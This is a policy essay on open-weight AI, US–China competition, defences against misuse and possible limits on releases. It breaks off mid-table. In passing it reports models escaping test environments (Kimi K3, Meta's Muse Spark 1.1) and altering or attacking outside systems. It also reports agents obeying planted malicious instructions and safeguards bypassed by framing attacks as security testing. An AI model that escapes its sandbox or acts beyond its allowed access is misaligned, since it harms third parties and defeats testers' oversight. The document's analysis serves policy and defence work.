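A cheaper option is for federal agencies to release the AI tools they build under open licences, as staff at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz propose in Mint's *To beat China, embrace open-source AI*. The firm has a financial interest in open-source companies. Releasing the tools would help other software developers, but few agencies train large models, so it wouldn't produce a rival to Kimi.

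### Trading antitrust protection for weights

Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer of the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, propose using a legal concession instead of money to get developers to release open models. The leading developers have asked Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats and distillation. Under the proposal, a developer that claims this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed independent risk tests.

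The protection has some value because American antitrust law forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself, but they judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, so a company can't be certain in advance that an agreement is legal. Lawfare suggests that this uncertainty may explain why some earlier joint safety work covered only models already on the market.

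Protection may not be worth releasing a set of weights, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already share information to detect distillation, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. If they can do the most urgent work without protection, they could decline the trade and keep their models closed.

The schedule also creates bad incentives when a model fails its tests. If the developer loses its protection, everyone involved has a reason to pass a doubtful model. If the developer keeps its protection anyway, it has a reason to submit models that will fail. One solution would be to require the developer to supply a weaker or trimmed substitute by a later date, and to have someone other than the developers choose and pay the testers.

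### Is there a model worth publishing?

Whichever programme pays for it, an open US model has to be good enough that people stop using Chinese models, safe enough to publish, and of little use to companies that want to copy the developer's best work. The Manhattan Institute thinks there is a zone where a model can meet all three conditions, "even if it is narrow".

The lag gives a rough idea of how narrow. Suppose an American developer publishes its closed models after a fixed delay, and the best Chinese open model is seven months behind in general ability but only four months behind in cyberattacks. An American model less than seven months old would be better overall. One more than four months old would be no better at cyberattacks than what attackers can already download. A model between four and seven months old therefore meets both conditions. Other estimates of the lag give different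 results:

| Chinese lag in general ability | Chinese lag in cyber ability | Age of an American model that is better overall but no better at cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 4 months | 4 to 8 months |
| 6 months | 4 months | 4 to 6 months |
| 6.5 months | 6.5 months | None |
| 3 months | 4 months | None |

The third row is close to the latest 2026 estimates for both abilities. The last row uses the Georgia Tech finding, quoted by Townhall, that open models catch up in about 13 weeks. So publishing old flagships probably doesn't work at present, or works for only a few weeks at a time. The calculation also leaves out biology, for which nobody has a good estimate of the lag.

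A developer can widen the zone by publishing a model that is strong in general but deliberately weak at dangerous tasks. An American developer would need to remove more dangerous ability than Moonshot did from Kimi K3.1 Pro, where trimming cancelled only about a sixth of the gain in cyber ability. The resulting model would probably also be worse at ordinary security work, and perhaps at coding, one of the main uses of the Chinese models it is meant to replace.

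A government programme could also make accepted risk ratchet up faster. If Washington pays only for models that beat the best Chinese one, the required performance goes up every few months. At some point no model will meet both that requirement and a fixed safety standard, and developers who have already spent the money will press officials to relax the standard. Washington should therefore set the limit on dangerous abilities separately from the performance requirement and accept that in some years nobody will qualify.

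Testing before release matters for American models too. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because the testing company had misconfigured the system, and it altered another company's internal systems. Tech Policy Press argued that Meta's plan to publish Muse Spark 1.2 was no reason to test it less rigorously. SmarterX reports that Thinking Machines has proposed releasing models in stages, starting with a monitored API and moving to open weights only when the evidence supports it. Staged release gives testers time to find problems, but it also uses up some of the few months in which the model is better than its Chinese competitors.

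The condition on copying is the easiest to satisfy. Anyone with a model's weights can inspect its design and generate unlimited training text, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. But a Chinese developer learns little from a model that is barely better than its own. An American company can also train a separate model on its flagship's outputs and publish only that one, as Meta did with Muse Glimmer. The published model passes on some of the flagship's abilities without revealing how the flagship works.

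### Would users switch?

A subsidised American model might only add to the capable models available to download. The Chinese weights would still be available, companies might use both, and Chinese developers could build on the American ones. On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models because they lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Companies that want lower costs would welcome another supplier but would have no reason to give up their existing ones.

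There is some evidence that users switch models quickly. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open models rose from 1.2% of the tokens on OpenRouter in late 2024 to peaks of nearly 30% in 2025, and that by April 2026 Chinese developers had more than 45% of weekly volume. Customers who switched that fast for a better price could switch again. Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor told the House committees that they choose models on performance, cost, speed and flexibility. An American model would have to compete on those terms, and its origin would decide only close cases.

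Cursor's plan to explore dropping Chinese models is weaker evidence. Its new owner, SpaceX, is developing the Grok models, and Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* notes that Cursor has helped train them. Cursor may be switching to its owner's models, which it would do without any public programme.

A government could pay developers partly according to use, so that they would earn little from a model few people used. But downloads are a poor measure of use, and a developer could inflate them. Use by federal contractors and traffic through independent hosts would be better measures, though incomplete.

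### Who bears the lost sales?

At the Georgia Tech prices, a closed model costs eight times as much per token as an open one. If a developer releases an open model nearly as capable as its closed flagship, customers have a good reason to switch to the open one.

Supporters can reply that some of those customers, such as start-ups looking for the cheapest tokens, would leave anyway once a Chinese model was good enough. But banks and defence contractors that won't use a Chinese model would gladly host an American one, and they may be among the developer's best customers. Bans on Chinese models enlarge this group, which makes closed American models more profitable and their developers less willing to publish. A government that wants both a ban and American open weights will therefore have to pay more for the weights.

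The subsidy might also have to continue for years. The House committees say that leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. A single American prize wouldn't match that support, although independent hosts would keep a published model cheap to use after the prize money ran out.

### What a safer model can and can't do

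Hedlin argues that the United States is better placed than any other country to develop safer open models, because it leads in safety research and has about 75% of the world's computing capacity. It could then spread its methods by releasing models that use them. This changes little for criminals, who can keep using GLM-5.3.

American open models would mostly benefit honest users. In CAISI's 2025 tests, agents running on DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider as agents running on two closed American models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such instructions at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so openness wasn't the cause. In June 2026 the consulting firm Booz Allen reported that three of the four Chinese coding models it tested wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. A company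 that switched to a sound American model would avoid these faults, which would also make the people it does business with safer, but the switch wouldn't protect a hospital from a ransomware gang.

This is a reason to buy secure, mid-sized models for agencies, hospitals and utilities and to pay for public testing, but a much weaker reason to spend tens of billions of dollars trying to publish the world's most capable model.

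### A successor for stranded users

If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their best models, an American programme would aim to replace those models rather than compete with them for users. Companies that had adapted Qwen or Kimi would need a successor they could run themselves. An American model would only have to beat the last open Chinese one, and this would get easier every month as closed models improved. A year later, an American developer could satisfy most of these companies by releasing the weights of a model well over a year old, without reducing its current sales much.

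If China stopped releasing weights, safety would become the harder condition to meet. An American release could give criminals dangerous abilities that they couldn't get from any newer Chinese model. The programme would then need to fund better translation, document work and ordinary coding, while keeping cyber and biological abilities at the level of the older Chinese models people had already downloaded. Developers don't yet know how to do that reliably, so Washington should fund the research while Chinese weights are still available.

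## What defences are needed once capable weights cannot be withdrawn?

An American open model might suit honest users better than Kimi or GLM, but criminals would still have the Chinese weights they have already downloaded. Governments can still reduce the damage those criminals do by getting software flaws fixed, having sellers of synthetic DNA check their customers, and helping hospitals and power companies prepare to recover from an attack. Defensive adaptation is the term for measures like these, which make society harder to harm with a capability that will spread anyway.

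### Avoidance, defence and remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain in which a developer creates a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and wider damage follows. Export controls and release thresholds act on the first two steps. Once anyone can download the weights, governments have to act on the later ones.

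Bernardi and colleagues divide these later measures into three types. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it does. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails to employees of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal documents. The company can hide its employees' contact details (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and plant false documents on its servers so the thief cannot trust what he steals (remedy).

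| | Cyberattack on a hospital | Deliberate release of a virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Prosecute gangs across borders | Screen orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defence | Repair software and limit what each account can reach | Detect outbreaks early and distribute protective equipment |
| Remedy | Restore systems from offline backups | Produce treatments and vaccines quickly |

Adaptation has an advantage over restricting models, because restrictions also block good uses. Removing virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to a terrorist, but also to students and to scientists working on a treatment. Screening DNA orders hinders the terrorist while letting students and scientists keep the full model.

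### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks governments should organise this work around a deadline. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* points out that although each new best model costs more to train than the last, the cost of matching a fixed level of ability falls quickly. A government trying to keep one dangerous ability from spreading would therefore have to watch more people and cheaper computers every year. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly notes that governments could control nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium.

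Toner therefore recommends making the most of the "adaptation buffer". This is the limited period when governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. It ends when the ability becomes widely available, but it can begin before any model has the ability, if testers see it coming. In other words,

buffer = advance warning + lag

Open models trail the best closed models by roughly four to eight months, depending on the ability and how it is measured. If testers in January correctly predict an ability that a closed model first shows in April, defenders have seven months to prepare before open models have it if the lag is four months, and eleven if it is eight. Better forecasting therefore gives defenders more time without restricting anyone's model. Governments can also give them more time by delaying open releases, and Toner supports limited efforts to do so.

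AISI drew the same conclusion from its measurements of the lag, warning that cyber defenders "have a short window to prepare" (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Some defences will take longer to build than any likely buffer allows. A water company can't replace all its old control systems in eight months, though it can disconnect many of them from the internet. Governments should start the slow work without waiting for a warning, and use the buffer for repairs that depend on knowing what the new ability is.

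Toner admits that the strategy may fail. Someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would end the buffer even if no new model were released.

### Giving defenders the model first

Closed developers can give defenders a head start. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme limited to a small group that included large software companies. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which started in February 2026, verifies security professionals' identities and lets them do work that the version open to the public might refuse.

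A small group is easier to supervise and less likely to leak access, but it leaves out most of the people who maintain software. Verifying applicants can extend access to more of them, including volunteers who maintain widely used open-source code, but it also gives impostors more chances to get in. Governments could vouch for hospitals' suppliers and foreign security teams before a model is ready, so that approval doesn't use up the buffer.

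An open-weight developer can also help defenders before it publishes. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it released the weights in August, according to Ding and Anderson. Its two-week delay left little time to fix anything complicated.

Early access also creates more work for the people who receive vulnerability reports. For each of the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found, somebody had to confirm the flaw, write a patch and check that it broke nothing else. Programmes that fund the search for flaws should also fund this work, especially when volunteers maintain the software.

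### From a flaw to an installed patch

A published patch protects only the machines that install it. Suppose that on 1 January a closed model first becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw. Defenders spend one month getting access, then three months finding the flaws and writing patches, which they publish on 1 May. The flaws affect 100,000 machines, and each month half of those still vulnerable install the patches.

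With a four-month lag, attackers can download an equivalent model on 1 May, when all 100,000 machines are still vulnerable. With an eight-month lag, they get it on 1 September, by which time owners have had four months to install the patches and 6,250 vulnerable machines remain. In general, the share still exposed when the open model arrives is

2^(−(L − P)/h)

where *L* is the lag, *P* is the time needed to produce the patches, and *h* is the time in which half the remaining machines install them. The formula applies when the patches come out before the open model, or on the same day.

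The next table shows what happens if defenders produce the patches two months sooner.

| Patches published | Vulnerable machines after a four-month lag | Vulnerable machines after an eight-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 100,000 | 6,250 |
| 1 March | 25,000 | About 1,600 |

Saving two months protects 75,000 more machines if the lag before Chinese developers catch up is short, but fewer than 5,000 if it is long. The shorter the lag, the more it is worth spending on faster access and repairs.

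Installing fixes faster would reduce the number of machines exposed after 1 May. All 100,000 would still be vulnerable on that day, but if owners halved the number every two weeks instead of every month, about 25,000 would remain vulnerable a month later instead of 50,000. Automatic updates would help, as would requiring suppliers to keep fixing products that hospitals and utilities still use.

Many old systems in energy and other critical sectors were never meant to be connected to the internet, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Some of these may never receive a patch, so their owners have to isolate or replace them.

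Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. CrowdStrike studied intrusions in the first half of 2026 that used publicly disclosed flaws, and 88% of them came within 48 hours of "release", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* (2026). It is unclear whether the 48 hours ran from the disclosure of the flaw or from the publication of a working attack. The figure covers only flaws that attackers chose to use, so it doesn't mean that they exploit 88% of all flaws this quickly. Still, a patch for a flaw that attackers want to use may be too late for any owner who takes a month to install it.

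### How attackers have used Chinese models

On 29 October 2026, CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model. The group used ARTEX, a free security-testing program that lets a language model plan and carry out an intrusion. A human operator gave instructions at decision points, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026).

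CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). The company also gave a figure of about 140 compromised targets, which includes cases where it had only moderate confidence. The main change was in speed and scale. CrowdStrike said the agents sometimes entered more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a human hacker typically enters up to 40.

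The campaign is good evidence that attackers use Chinese models, but weaker evidence about open weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* says the group may have run the model on its own computers, but investigators have not established this. If the group used DeepSeek's service instead, DeepSeek could have closed the account. A group working for the Chinese state might also get access to a Chinese model that the public can't download.

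Other attackers seem to have similar preferences. The FBI said in an alert on 13 November that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it had analysed. DeepSeek's Flash models led because they were capable and cheap, and had no observable safeguards when users presented the work as security testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026).

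As of August, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* also reports that state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 could not always identify the model, and the groups might also have become more active for other reasons. Still, governments that test only the most capable Chinese release could miss the cheaper one that criminals use.

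American models have the same problem to a lesser degree. TeamT5 also found a group using Anthropic's Claude Code inside a Taiwanese company's systems. ARTEX's documentation suggests it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. ARTEX's developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies continued to circulate, as copies of released model weights would if their developer withdrew them.

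### What the Kimi K3 test found

Vapor Panda's agents worked under a human operator. In July, Kimi K3 completed the simulated company network without a human operator in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if directed to do so and given initial access. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive tasks.

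Triggering alarms carried no penalty for the model on this undefended network, so the test is weak evidence of how it would perform against well-guarded companies. The simulation may be fairly realistic for a small business or a local council with nobody watching its network.

A separate test in August received more attention. Frontier Security, an American security company, reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment built by AISI (The Straits Times, *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026). The model found loopholes that let it reach the internet (Moon, *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, 2026), but it did not try to break into other companies' systems. American models had also escaped from tests that summer, and some had attacked outside organisations. The episode is a reason to build better testing environments,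 but it adds little to what the institutes had already measured about Kimi K3's usefulness to an attacker.

### Defending against fast but ordinary attacks

The attacks recorded so far mostly exploit old weaknesses. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that tools such as ARTEX usually succeed through leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Using Mythos to find new flaws does not address leaked passwords. The buffer has already run out for these old weaknesses, and organisations need to fix them whatever the next Chinese model can do.

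The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to numerous such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators. It gives organisations the familiar advice to take unnecessary systems off the internet, install patches, use login methods that resist phishing, and divide their networks so that an intruder who enters one part can't reach the rest. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) also quotes Florian Roth of Nextron Systems, who thinks that obscurity no longer protects anyone. Skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets because their time was scarce, but agents can examine everyone.

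The speed of attacks is harder to deal with. In one case, an agent went from searching for leaked passwords to taking data in five minutes. Roth notes that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to shut down a working system can take an hour. Defenders could let software make that decision, but a false alarm might then shut down a hospital's records system. Attackers don't care whether their agents break something. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon of the NCSC calls this an "inconvenient truth" for defenders and recommends automating the least risky actions first.

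Current AI attack tools are easy to notice because they make so many requests, and they tend to interact with whatever they find, including decoys. Defenders can therefore use decoy passwords and files to detect an intrusion early and waste the agent's time. Later tools may be stealthier, the NCSC warned, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). In November, Google predicted sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Google sells security services, but its forecast is specific enough to check by May 2027.

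### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory work as well as advice. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* points out that nobody can watch for dangerous requests once a model runs on the user's own computer. But companies that make synthetic DNA can still check each order and the customer's identity. They compare the order with sequences from dangerous organisms and investigate any match before shipping. This screening works the same way whether the customer got advice from Kimi, a closed American model or a textbook.

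The American rules have depended on research funding. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal money to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but no new version appeared by the deadline. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 repeated the funding requirement, called for enforcement instead of reliance on suppliers' assurances, and proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers.

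Companies in the European Union were screening voluntarily when the European Commission proposed binding checks in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. Such a proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

A DNA-screening rule tied to federal grants doesn't cover private buyers, and a national law doesn't cover suppliers abroad. Each supplier sees only its own orders, so it may not know that another has just refused the same customer. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, in which case the screening has to happen in the machine instead of at the supplier. A law that covers every sale, with shared records of refusals and screening built into the machines, would close much of these gaps. It would work better if the US, the EU and their allies adopted compatible rules.

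AI can also weaken screening. In October 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, they worked with screening companies on a fix, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Defenders used this small adaptation buffer well, but the software still missed about 3% of those designs, so screening needs regular testing and updates.

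### How much do models help a novice?

The more a model improves a novice's chances, an effect researchers call uplift, the more urgent these defences are. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for known biological threats, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp of" meaningfully helping novices create them. OpenAI based that judgement on model evaluations, which can miss the practical difficulties of laboratory work.

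*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Active Site, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. The 153 participants attempted tasks that resemble parts of the work of making a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, so there was no sign of an overall benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling these results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

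That range includes a small harm and a large benefit. Few people in either group finished, so the trial could not have detected a modest improvement in the overall result. It also used models from mid-2025, and open models have since surpassed many of them. The result is reassuring about the models available then, but it is no reason for governments to postpone screening, which would take years to set up across several countries.

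### Safeguards inside the weights

Developers can also try to publish weights that are harder to misuse. Trained refusals are not enough, and thousands of models without them are already on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. A tamper-resistant safeguard has to survive further training by someone who wants to defeat it.

Filtering the original training data is the most promising method so far. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats before training several models with 6.9 billion weights each. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge when trained on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They did more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after the original training. The paper found no loss of unrelated abilities.

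A serious weakness of the method is that a filtered model could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt. A user with the right documents, or a model that can search for them, could therefore get around part of the safeguard. The models tested were also far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a larger model might work out some of what the filter removed.

Filters also mislabel some text, a problem that later work tries to address. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models so that knowledge of a chosen subject collected in one part of the weights, which they then deleted. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after a standard method of making a finished model forget. The result is early, since the largest model had only about 254 million weights.

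Both methods suit biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out much specialised virology without harming a coding assistant, but finding a flaw in a program uses many of the same skills as repairing one. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material struck a good balance between cost and effectiveness but was "not perfect".

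### Can the West get Chinese developers to use them?

Western governments can't order Moonshot to filter its data, and they have no common standard to point to. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found that safety practices differ widely between developers and countries, and that there is no widely adopted rule for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

The US and its allies can make the safeguards easier to adopt. If AISI or CAISI published good filters for biological text, a Chinese developer could use them without revealing its own data or asking for permission. Attackers can learn from a published filter which subjects worry governments, so the institutes would have to share some details only with trusted developers.

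Buyers have some influence too. A European hospital group or an American cloud company could require independent evidence that a model resists attempts to restore dangerous knowledge. Because the weights are public, a Western institute can test this without the developer's cooperation. It would fine-tune each major release on a fixed set of dangerous material and report how much training it took to restore the knowledge. A bad result would come too late to stop the release, but it could drive away customers and affect how the developer trains its next model.

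Pressure from within China is the most likely to work. Beijing's draft ban on exporting some offensive cyber tools already gives developers a reason to limit their models' offensive cyber capabilities. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, according to Ding and Anderson. Western technical help would be useful if those standards cover biological knowledge and resistance to fine-tuning. Nobody abroad can impose these safeguards if Chinese officials and developers see no benefit in them.

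### Where defence falls short

Some attacks will remain easier than the defence against them. An attacker needs only one weakness, while a company has to protect every system it runs. After a biological attack, as Amodei argued, a vaccine could take years. Early detection and stocks of protective equipment would reduce deaths but wouldn't make the attack harmless. Delaying an open release is therefore worth more for dangers like this than for those a patch can fix.

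Money is another limit. Setting up a team to monitor a network is usually slow and often expensive. Companies that publish models don't pay for it, and the hospitals and councils that must pay are often the least able to. A Western government could tax its own developers to help them pay, but it couldn't collect from DeepSeek. Most of the money will have to come from public budgets and the companies that own the networks.

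Chinese openness is only part of the reason these defences are needed. Companies would have to replace old systems and weak passwords even if every developer kept its weights private. Criminals also steal access to closed models. Amazon found attackers stealing the keys that customers use to reach AI services and using them to fund further theft, according to The Vanguard USA. The NCSC's annual report attributed much of Britain's exposure to years of neglected maintenance.

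### If China stops publishing

If Chinese developers withheld their best weights, almost all of these defences would still be worthwhile. Attackers would still have the cheap DeepSeek models they seem to prefer. DNA screening would be just as useful, since it doesn't depend on which model a customer used.

The main change would be that new abilities took longer to reach criminals. Early access for defenders could then cover more software, and more owners could install the patches before an open equivalent appeared. In the example, a lag of 12 months would leave about 400 of the 100,000 machines vulnerable, instead of all of them or 6,250. Governments could not count on a lag that long, because a leak or another developer's release could end it at any time.

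If China closed its best models, tamper-resistant weights would matter less for new Chinese models and more for Western ones, which might then be the most capable models available to download. Western governments should also ask the operators of Chinese AI services to provide a contact who answers abuse reports within hours. The operators could close attackers' accounts, but they would need to act quickly because an AI agent can finish an intrusion overnight.

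## Would a closed Chinese frontier revive the case for US limits on open releases?

If Chinese developers withheld their best weights, the most capable model anyone could download might soon be American. US limits on publishing weights would then hinder criminals more, because they could no longer get the same abilities from Moonshot or Z.ai a few months later. This strengthens the case for limits on publishing models with a few dangerous abilities, provided the Chinese withdrawal lasts. It does much less to justify a general limit on American open models, because honest users would need those models more if they could no longer get the best Chinese ones.

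### The ceding-ground argument

Opponents of US limits usually argue that the limits would cede ground to China. Their argument has three premises:

1. People who want to misuse an American model can soon download an equivalent Chinese one, so withholding the American weights prevents little harm.
2. Honest users who want downloadable weights will move to Chinese models.
3. That move harms American interests.

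The first premise comes from NTIA, which warned in 2024 that the risks would persist whatever the United States did unless other capable countries also restricted weights. The other two come from Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, which predicts that shutting down American open development would shift the spread of open AI towards Chinese models, and that the country whose models others build on will gain revenue and lasting influence over standards and security. It also argues that limiting US open releases could not slow Chinese progress. That is probably true, but a limit meant to keep a hacking tool from criminals can succeed without slowing Chinese developers.

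Hedlin makes all three points. He adds that closed American models cannot win back these users, because many of the users want to modify a model and keep their data on their own machines.

Good evidence supports the second premise. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March, was built on DeepSeek V3 with some Japanese government money, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Rakuten chose a Chinese base while American open models were still available, and would have had fewer alternatives without them.

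The third premise is harder to assess. A company that runs Chinese weights on its own servers usually pays the Chinese developer nothing and sends it no data. Influence can still come, more subtly, through the model's answers. The Manhattan Institute cites a CAISI finding that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when testers used downloaded copies and asked in English. It also concedes there is no public evidence of a state-planted backdoor in any Chinese model.

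### What closure would change

The first premise would fail gradually. When Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, criminals would still have the latest ones, so an American model with the same abilities would add little. A year later, a new American release could offer abilities that no downloadable Chinese model had. But the premise would hold as long as even one leading Chinese developer kept publishing.

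Whether users would still move to Chinese models depends on why they want open weights. A start-up looking for cheap tokens could switch to a Chinese API, which Beijing's draft export rules would not restrict. A hospital that has to keep patient records on its own servers could not use such a service. If Washington also stopped American releases, the hospital would be left with an ageing model, which would harm it without benefiting China.

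The harm to American interests would involve fewer users but could be greater per user, because a Chinese API lacks the privacy and permanence of a downloaded model.

### What a limit is worth

Suppose a limit stops an American developer from publishing a model's weights. The limit prevents one unit of harm for each month until someone else publishes equally capable weights, but the US loses a total of eight units of benefit from sales, research and influence. If the wait lasts *W* months, the limit's net benefit is *W* − 8 units. The wait starts when the American developer would have published, which may be well after a closed model first reached the same capability.

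With a five-month wait, the limit prevents five units of harm but causes eight units of loss, a net loss of three. It breaks even at eight months, and an 18-month wait yields a net gain of ten. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured either the harm prevented or the loss.

Closure would probably change the cost as well as the wait. The cost could fall to four, for example, because fewer users would leave for China, or rise to 20, because American developers would be giving up a market that Chinese developers had just left.

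| Wait for equal weights | Cost of 4 | Cost of 8 | Cost of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | +1 | −3 | −15 |
| 18 months | +14 | +10 | −2 |

The cost in the table is a fixed sum, but part of it would grow the longer users went without the model. Suppose the limit costs 5.5 units at the start and another half a unit each month. The total is still eight units over five months, but it rises to 14.5 over 18 months, leaving a net gain of only 3.5. If the monthly cost were as high as the monthly harm prevented, the limit would never be worthwhile, however long the wait.

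The harm a limit prevents can also shrink over time, because an ability to attack software becomes less dangerous as owners repair it. If that harm starts at one unit a month and falls by a tenth each month, an 18-month limit prevents about 8.5 units in total instead of 18, barely more than the eight units lost by imposing it. Nobody can protect people from a new virus as quickly as owners can repair software, so a long delay is worth more for biological abilities than for most cyber ones.

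### Which limits could Washington consider?

Mandatory testing before publication would be the mildest limit. The developer or an outside laboratory would fine-tune the model to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and report the result. MacCarthy proposes banning any model that fails a safety assessment, which would depend on such tests. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers that would let a developer release a model more openly if a rigorous risk assessment supports it. A developer might then publish a harmless model outright, share a riskier one with vetted researchers, and offer the most dangerous only as a monitored service.

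Testing models before release limits open releases only if developers can't publish a model that fails. While Chinese developers keep releasing open weights, a US developer whose model is blocked loses users, and criminals wait only a few months for a Chinese substitute. If China stopped those releases, blocking the US model could keep the dangerous capability from criminals for much longer.

Washington could instead require a delay. The developer would sell access to the model for, say, six months and then publish the weights. In the meantime, testers could watch for misuse and defenders could fix software flaws the model found, though a delay would do little about biological weapons. While China's best models stay open, an equivalent Chinese model might appear just as the six months ended, and the American one would lose much of its appeal. If China closed its best models, the American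 model would still be worth downloading after the delay.

A licence requirement would go further by barring developers from publishing models above some threshold without permission. In October, Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed requiring federal approval before high-risk AI systems are released, as part of a charter scheme modelled on national bank regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes this as a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill.

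The threshold would be difficult to set. A rule based on size would miss small models that do serious damage. NTIA pointed out that people make child sexual abuse images with models far below 10 billion weights. A rule based on ability would catch more of the right models, but officials would have to keep updating the tests. A licensing office that took six months to review each model would also use up much of the time in which the model was worth publishing. The Straits Times reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross claimed any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours, which is an exaggeration.

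Finally, developers can set their own ceilings without a new law. A company might promise never to publish a model that can carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network. Today, the release of a Chinese model with the same ability can soon make that promise pointless. If China's best models were closed, the main threat to the promise would be another American developer. If Meta kept to a ceiling and a start-up did not, criminals would download the start-up's model. Voluntary ceilings would work only if every American developer near the frontier adopted one, which is the best argument for backing them with a law.

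### What US law allows

In early December 2026, no federal law required developers to get approval before publishing model weights. Export law came closest to giving the government the power to require it. BIS exempted open weights from its January 2025 rule because it judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). The word "currently" left room for BIS to reconsider, and a Chinese withdrawal from open releases would be a good reason to do so.

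BIS would first have to rewrite its regulations, which exempt published technology. Export controls are also a poor tool here because they are designed to keep technology from foreigners, and Just Security observes that they do little about misuse at home. A developer could still give the weights to Americans whose identity it had checked, and one of them could misuse or leak the file.

Members of Congress have proposed more direct powers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several bills, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill Anthropic has shared with lawmakers.

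| Proposal | Who could stop a model | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|
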